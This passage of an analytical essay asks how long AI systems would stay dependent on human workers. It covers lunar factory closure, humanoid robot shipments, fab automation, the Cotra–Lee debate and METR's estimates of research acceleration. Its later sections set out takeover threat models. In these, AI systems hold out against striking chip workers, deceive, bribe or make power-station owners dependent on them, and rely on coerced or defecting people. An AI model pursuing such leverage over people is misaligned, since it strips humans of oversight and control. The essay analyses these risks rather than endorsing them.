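If $m$ is 0.5, a shortfall of 100 kinds grows to 200. If $m$ is 0.9, it grows to 1,000, and if $m$ is 1 or more, it grows without end. The team pointed out that the world economy already makes all its own machines, so closure is possible on that scale, at least with human workers. They did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

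Earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that 90 to 96% closure was attainable, but for factories that did not copy themselves. The remaining "vitamin parts", which were light but hard to make, would come from Earth. They included ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics.

The last few percent are expensive even for raw materials. The team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process to get enough of element $n$ for each kilogram of finished machinery:

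$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{E_n I_n}$$

Here $O_n$ is the element's share of the machinery, $I_n$ is its share of the soil and $E_n$ is the fraction that the factory recovers. The element with the highest $R_n$ determines how much soil the factory needs. The factory could get over 90% of its materials from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. Getting all of them took 2,984 kilograms if the factory used the 84 elements of American industry. Designing the factory around 18 elements cut that to 45 kilograms, a far larger reduction than better mining could have achieved.

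These percentages are misleading for AI because they measure weight. A factory that is 96% closed may still lack the chips AI runs on, which weigh almost nothing. The lunar factory could import chips from Earth, but self-sufficient AI would have to make its own. It would need closure near 100%, which *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls the most critical issue for self-replication. AI would help most with control, since the 1980 team thought people on Earth might have to supervise the factory remotely.

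### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. Timothy B. Lee, who debated this with her in 2026, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mostly about the physical world, as Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years.

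Humanoid robots are not very useful yet, and Cotra suspects that the AI controlling them limits them more than their hardware does. Lee places more emphasis on the hardware. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing.

Remote-controlled machines are good evidence for Cotra's view. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have used them to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook that has no sense of touch. Evidently, a good enough mind can do a lot of skilled work with a mediocre hand. Lee partly accepts this, saying that cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks even with poor hands, perhaps after people fitted existing machines with bigger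 knobs.

Lee's point about durability is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades, whereas he imagines a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. If robots have to repair each other, the share of their labour left for other work is

$$1 - \frac{r}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of days a robot works between breakdowns and $r$ is the number of robot-days each repair takes, including making the spare parts. A robot that breaks down weekly and takes one day to fix leaves 86% of its labour for other work. If the repair takes seven robot-days, nothing is left, however many robots there are. Human mechanics can keep such robots going today, so a robot may be commercially useful long before it could help sustain an AI population alone.

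Public figures on how often humanoid robots break down are scarce. MERICS reports an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

### How many robots there are

Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two:

| Who counted | Whose robots | Shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | All makers | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | All makers | over 22,000 |
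| IDC | All makers | nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | over 30,000 |
| Committee of 100 | Chinese makers | over 40,000 |

ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) provides the first and fourth figures, Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) provides IDC's, and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) provides the last. The two highest counts come from Chinese industry bodies, which may define a humanoid more loosely and have a reason to prefer large numbers. Counterpoint has since counted over 16,000 more shipments in the third quarter, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026).

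All the counts are far above those of a year earlier. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that shipments rose by nearly 300%. Lee said that a rapid takeoff in numbers, even of mediocre humanoids, would be a sign that he was wrong. But only 13% of the robots in Counterpoint's count went into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots. If they are half as efficient as people, they do about as much work per hour as 2,000 people. IDC (2026) found that over 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. The takeoff so far is therefore weaker evidence against Lee than the totals suggest.

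Cotra asked Lee whether people should simply extrapolate robot production once robots were good enough, as with solar panels. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it starts, but said that the time needed to make robots reliable is not. Waymo's self-driving software, for example, handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but the time needed to reach 99.99% proved very hard to predict. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid with all the necessary abilities to the hundred million or billion that he thinks would be needed.

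Counterpoint expects shipments of over 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026. If output doubled every year after that, manufacturers would have built about 51 million by the end of 2035, half of them in the final year. That roughly matches the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess, though a larger AI population would need more robots. Her date therefore looks possible in terms of robot numbers, if the doubling continues for nine years and the robots are good enough.

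Parts shortages and the time it takes to build factories could slow robot production. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) find that the tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a strong, slow movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million a year of one type, and a simple humanoid needs six, so current production could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually more than two years in the West.

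Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027. They think the industry could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. IDC's market forecast for 2030 is about 510,000. Yearly doubling would give 800,000, which is above IDC's forecast but below Denain and Rivière's estimates. The fastest-growing of their historical comparisons is American synthetic rubber, whose output rose 4.65-fold a year during the Second World War.

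### Robots building robots

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought consider what would happen if robots ran them instead. They estimate that robots and the factories that make them could copy themselves about once a year, assuming that AI has automated all cognitive work but physical technology is no better than today's.

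Binder gets a similar figure from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder assumes that AI can do all human work at a competitive cost and that production methods stay as they were in 2017. Output could then double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth is slower today because new factories are of little use without workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An automated economy could build its workers too. If it reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months.

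Growth would be slower at first because such an economy would begin with few robots and too few machine tools to make more. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years.

Both estimates assume the full automation that Cotra and Lee disagree about, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Tables of whole industries also don't show single components that are hard to make, such as the mirrors in ASML's EUV machines, which would be a tiny part of some much larger industry's purchases.

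Binder argues that a few tasks only humans can do would not limit growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because people would move over from the other 19 tasks. This argument assumes that people are alive to do the remaining task. Without them, production would stop unless AI systems could do that task too.

Cotra can also imagine AI systems skipping humanoid robots by designing small, semi-biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks such machines might take decades to develop.

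### Jobs that need someone on site

Lee expects many tasks to need people for a long time, because automating them often won't be profitable. A robot bolted to the factory floor is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid, and a person can carry boxes of parts to it. Companies would then automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire someone to do the rest.

The last 1% of the work, which still needs people, is scattered around the world. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable or thread fibre through a crawl space, and a mine in Chile needs someone on site. As a hypothetical example, if 100,000 sites each needed four people to cover every shift, they would need 400,000 people in total. If those people were busy only 1% of the time, 4,000 could do the same work if it were all in one place. The number of people needed can therefore stay high even after machines have taken over nearly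 all the work.

Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but AI developers later automated coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time by training models on a very broad range of text. She expects something similar for physical work. If so, a robot able to handle surprises in a fab could also handle many of those in a mine, even if no one had found it worthwhile to automate that mine. A robot would still have to be at the mine, so Lee's argument would be about how many robots are needed.

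### If every chip worker vanished

Tacit knowledge could be an obstacle even with plenty of capable robots. Lee thinks that if every chip worker vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, despite having billions of dexterous hands.

Cotra replies that AI systems would already have learned much of this knowledge, because companies would have trained them to do the vanished workers' jobs. Cotra also replies that AI might become so good at learning that it could start without this knowledge, read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

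Chipmakers have begun to do some of what the first reply requires. Samsung has built a platform that shares live data from its production lines with the makers of its equipment and parts, and it hopes to use the platform as a basis for fabs without workers (TechNews, 2026). A computer can record machine settings, which are the kind of thing Lee had in mind, more easily than a technician's manual work. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, reports that routine maintenance is expected to be the first target of Samsung's new robot team because it still depends heavily on engineers. ETNews (2026) confirmed in late November that the team was at work.

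Samsung wants unmanned fabs by 2030, a goal that *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) links to a costly dispute over bonuses. The work seems to be at an early stage. In November 2026, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were reportedly still agreeing on how to charge the mobile robots in their fabs (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). Even an unmanned fab would depend on people elsewhere for its chemicals, spare parts and new machines.

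The cases in earlier chapters are mixed evidence for Cotra's second reply. Soviet engineers had IBM's manuals and machines but struggled for years to mass-produce chips, partly because they had so little output to learn from. A more intelligent learner would need fewer experiments, but each would still take time because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps before anyone can test the finished chip.

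AI systems would have to relearn chipmaking before too many of their existing chips failed. If this took three years, many of the chips would still be working, but if it took the decades that Lee suggests, nearly all would have failed. AI Impacts argues that an AI system could be confident of making its own replacements only after testing every skill in the supply chain. The most convincing evidence for Cotra's view would therefore be a fab that AI systems had started up and kept running with no experienced staff.

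### People with earpieces

Cotra also proposed a weaker milestone, in which AI systems depend on a small number of people who need no special training. The people would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI systems would need. Cotra asked whether a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thought tens of millions was more realistic at first, then said he did not know whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions, because the jobs are so scattered. The number matters because people's leverage over AI systems depends on it. Replacing a million people in many countries would be a huge undertaking, but a thousand would be much easier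 to replace or win over.

Forethought's researchers think AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, before robots replace that labour. People would have to learn new jobs very quickly from instructions. The Stalingrad tractor works was slow to reach full output even with American engineers on site, though bad steel and missing machines caused much of the delay. An AI guiding each worker through an earpiece could give far more attention than a few foreign engineers, but workers would still need to practise the manual skills.

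## How AI agents differ from nations trying to end a dependence

The Stalingrad tractor works had to train its new workers one at a time, but once an AI agent has learned a job, its owner can copy it onto every available computer. However, agents lack things that even the poorest countries in these cases had, such as land, a labour force and a government.

### What agents have and lack

Being able to copy skills makes it faster to end a dependence. Firms that build fabs still pass on their skills through mentors, according to the industry association SEMI, and even established contractors vary in skill from region to region. If a country needs 2,000 technicians for each of ten fabs, and each technician takes two years to train, it has to pay for 40,000 years of training. An AI agent might take longer than two years to learn the work, but it would have to learn it only once, because its skills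 could then be copied.

Copying an AI agent helps to spread a skill more than to acquire it. Soviet chipmakers had too few production runs to learn from, and copies of their engineers would not have added any. Copies also share blind spots, so if ten fabs use copies of the same agent, a fault that one misses may go unnoticed in all ten.

Agents also escape dependence faster because they need no food or housing. Stalin's government took grain from starving villages to pay for machines, and the Stalingrad factory struggled to keep workers partly because it could not house them. Agents do need electricity and a steady supply of replacement chips, so people may still have to consume less if a data centre and a town need power from the same station.

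Agents may not need a second supply chain either. A country that wants its own chips has to duplicate factories that already exist abroad, whereas machines could take over jobs one by one in the fabs, mines and power stations that people run now. Those fabs could keep making the best chips throughout, so agents would not have to catch up with the leading chipmakers. This makes ending the dependence faster, and it may matter more than the copying of skills.

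AI agents would end a dependence much more slowly than nations because they have only what their owners let them use. Nations that started self-sufficiency drives already had workers, land, the power to tax and a working economy. Huawei had customers, engineers and revenue when it lost TSMC as a supplier. An agent that wanted a chip factory for its own purposes would have to earn or steal the money, or talk people into building one. Construction would take years, while AI companies replace their models every few months, and each replacement gives people a chance to change the agents' goals.

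Agents also have no state to coordinate them. China could order its chipmakers to buy half of their new equipment from domestic firms, and South Korea could direct about half of all domestic credit. No authority can impose such a plan on agents that belong to rival companies. Copies of one model might cooperate better than a ministry and its factories do, but they would still have no tax revenue. The lack of a state would greatly slow a deliberate attempt by agents to end their dependence on human workers, but it would hardly matter if companies replaced those workers for their own reasons.

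### Suppliers who want to automate

Countries often needed technology that foreign governments would not let them buy. The Soviet Union failed to buy a complete chip plant, and SMIC cannot buy EUV machines. By contrast, the companies that AI agents depend on have a commercial reason to end the agents' need for human workers, whether or not they want AI to be independent. Cotra expects that once AI systems can handle every part of their own production, AI companies, fabs and toolmakers "will race to automate their own activities" to make production faster and cheaper.

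Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation by more than a couple of years once AI systems are capable of it. The AI industry does not mainly sell to consumers in heavily regulated markets, and its culture favours new technology. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can take over its work. Cotra also expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the supply chain by then, so companies could quickly switch to the newest ones.

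Demand for chips supports this argument. Cotra and Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable. Cotra said that AI companies were already straining TSMC, which was not expanding fast enough for the demand she expected within a year or two. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, added that a shortage of trained people keeps coming up in discussions of moving chipmaking to the United States.

Lee was less sure that automating the work would save much money. He asked whether staffing limits a fab, since machines probably do most of the routine work already and staff step in when one breaks. If a fab spent $2 billion a year on its building and equipment and $200 million on staff, replacing every employee with free robots would cut its costs by only 9%. But if the robots let the owner open a second fab that it could not otherwise staff, it would gain that fab's entire output. The case for a race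 therefore depends heavily on a shortage of skilled people. The scarcest skills may be the unwritten ones, which Lee thinks AI would have trouble learning.

Robots can also spread slowly even when they work. Six years before the conversation, Lee saw Starship's lunch delivery robots and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that the reasons include thin margins, maintenance labour and the engineering needed to make robots reliable. An advanced fab probably has better margins than a lunch delivery service, though some of the mines and trucking firms that supply it may not.

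Cotra's view of regulation seems more convincing for robots inside a fab than for new buildings. A robot in a fab does not need the approvals that a driverless taxi does, but fabs and power plants need permits. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports figures from the engineering firm Exyte, which says a fab takes about 38 months to build in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. Exyte attributes the difference to permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction in the United States. *No Permits No Fabs*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that American fabs need regulatory help at the local, state and federal levels to open on time. An extra 19 months would fit within Cotra's couple of years, but only if companies built the mines, power plants and fabs at the same time.

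People could also refuse to help, as Lee hopes they would. Technicians who realize they are training their replacements might keep their best techniques to themselves, strike or vote for a ban. Refusal would work best early, while the industry still needs many people, but the threat may become obvious only later. Workers would also have to stay united against employers who can offer some of them more money and who fear rivals will automate first.

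Some workers already value AI agents above many of their colleagues. Asked a hypothetical survey question at OpenAI, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep its best coding agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). But AI researchers are an unusual group, and fab technicians might answer very differently.

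### A bound on speed

AI can speed up design and analysis much more than it can speed up some physical steps. Let $f$ be the share of a project's time that goes on physical steps that cannot be hurried, and let AI make everything else $s$ times faster. Then

$$t_{\text{new}} = t_{\text{old}} \left( \frac{1-f}{s} + f \right)$$

ASML and its customers took 18 years to get from an EUV prototype to commercial chips. If half of that time could not be sped up and AI made the rest ten times faster, the work would take 9.9 years. If only a fifth could not be sped up, it would take about 5 years.

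| Share that cannot be hurried | Rest 2 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.8 years | 5.0 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 13.5 years | 9.9 years | 9.0 years |
| 0.8 | 16.2 years | 14.8 years | 14.4 years |

When $f$ is 0.5 or more, it hardly matters whether AI makes the rest of the work ten times faster or instant. But these values of $f$ are assumptions, and evidence from real projects gives only a rough idea of the true value.

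Fab construction provides some of that evidence. According to Exyte's figures, Taiwanese builders finish a fab in at most half the time American builders take. At least half of the American building time is therefore avoidable, which puts $f$ at 0.5 or less for an American fab.

CSET's data on 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020, reported by TrendForce, suggest less room for improvement. The average time from groundbreaking to production was 736 days in the United States, 654 in Taiwan and 584 in Japan. If American builders matched Japan's average, they would still take 79% as long as they do now. Exyte's figures also include design and permits, so much of the American delay may come before groundbreaking. That 79% is an upper limit on the time needed, since Japanese projects presumably have avoidable delays too.

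Some of the remaining delay is commercial. Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs* reports that installing the machines accounts for about half of a fab's cost, and that owners may leave finished building shells empty during a slump. *Accelerating Semiconductor Fab Construction*, by the large construction company Bechtel, reports that many materials take over a year to arrive. Part of that wait is probably due to a backlog of orders, which more factories making those materials could shorten.

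Other steps have to follow a fixed order. *Closing the Loop*, by the builder JE Dunn, explains that the cleanroom, where chips are made, must meet its cleanliness standard before installers bring in the machines. A typical chip factory has 1,200 of these machines and takes 6,000 construction workers three to five years to build, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. Robots could work through the night, but they would still have to wait just as long for concrete to set.

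Equipment testing may be harder to speed up than construction. SK Hynix spent two to three years getting ASML's immersion machines to work well, which included both waiting for wafers and working out what had gone wrong. Suppose a test wafer spends ten weeks in the fab and engineers then study it for two weeks. Then $f$ is 0.83, and an AI that analysed the wafer instantly would cut each round from twelve weeks to ten.

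The AI could save far more by choosing better experiments, testing many settings at once, or replacing some tests with simulations, because it would then need fewer rounds. The formula's bound therefore applies only if the list of physical steps stays fixed.

### How fast AI research is moving

The best evidence on how much AI can speed up skilled work comes from AI research. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, sent staff to the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.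 When METR included other developers' models, its estimate of the rate of improvement fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate.

Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast if the overall pace of AI progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments.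 If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Researchers have also used up some of the easier ideas, so Cotra's best guess is now about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

If labour speeds up tenfold but the work as a whole speeds up only twofold, $f$ in the formula above is 0.44. This estimate is weak because the tenfold figure depends partly on Cotra's assumptions. But it suggests that even software research, which needs no concrete or test wafers, behaves as if more than two-fifths of the time it takes could not be shortened.

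The amount of code produced is an even less reliable measure of progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, infers that coding agents more than doubled researchers' total output, though some colleagues disagree.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks agent use, researchers' time, code, experiments and a capability index at OpenAI. EconoTimes reports that in October, working without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave to agents. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models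 to users.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% reliability, the forecasts imply that AI can complete tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents complete at work. If real research is that much harder than a benchmark, the gap may be even wider for repairing a broken machine in a fab.

Neither METR nor OpenAI measured physical production. METR's figures come from benchmark scores, and it considers their connection to broader real-world ability uncertain. OpenAI's figures come from research done on computers. Agents could become excellent at writing training code and still be unable to do physical work such as replacing a pump. Mistakes in physical production can also be more serious. A failed software experiment may waste only some computing time, whereas a wrong setting in a chip factory can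 ruin wafers after weeks of processing.

Faster research could still lead to better software for robots, but for now it probably makes agents more dependent on fabs because it uses so much computing power. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, though a shift to more expensive models may explain part of the rise.

### Partial independence

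People could lose much of their bargaining power long before AI systems can do without them. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

In a dispute, the side that can hold out longer has an advantage. Suppose robots could run power stations and cool data centres but could not make chips, and everyone in the chip industry stopped work. If 14 to 20% of AI chips failed each year, about half would still be running after three to five years. People who relied on AI for payments, deliveries and hospitals might give in within weeks. Russia's airlines have shown how long an operator can keep using its existing equipment if it can maintain it.

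Cotra told Lee that once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern. The type of work matters as well as the number of workers. If the jobs need no training, even a million workers might have little leverage, because an AI could replace any striker with almost anyone. But if making new chips still depends on the few people who can polish EUV mirrors, those people could stop production by themselves.

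Automation would also shift leverage from workers to owners. A company that replaced every worker in its power station could still switch the power off, so AI systems would need the owner's permission even without needing human labour. A few owners could act much faster than millions of workers, but an AI system would have fewer people to deceive, bribe or make dependent on it.

Cotra expects a period when it is unclear how replaceable the remaining workers are. People might easily overestimate their leverage then. The owner of a power station could test how replaceable the staff are by sending them home for a month, but few would want to risk the equipment.

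### The best cases for a long and a short dependence

The strongest argument that AI agents will depend on people for decades is that automation may stop being profitable before it covers the whole supply chain. Companies would then leave the remaining jobs, at remote mines, small suppliers and old substations, to people, as Lee expects. Agents could not easily finish the automation themselves because they own nothing and have no state to pay for unprofitable work. Someone would have to want self-sufficient AI for its own sake, and people would probably have years to notice and object. Very fast progress in software might not change this much. Even in AI research, ten times the labour seems to yield only about twice the progress, and physical industry probably has more steps that cannot be hurried. Past national drives for self-sufficiency support this argument, since most of those that produced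 anything still needed imported parts, machines or designs.

The best argument that the dependence will end early is that the historical record reflects how quickly humans learn, and AI may soon learn much faster. Cotra notes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026) also reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would clearly stop AI research from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

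A superintelligent system might design simpler machines that need fewer kinds of parts, much as the NASA team reduced what its lunar factory needed by using fewer elements. It would start with the world's existing factories and rich companies eager to automate them. General-purpose robots like those Cotra expects could also take over jobs not worth automating one by one. If a few thousand cooperative people could fill the remaining gaps, AI systems might have little reason to bargain with everyone else.
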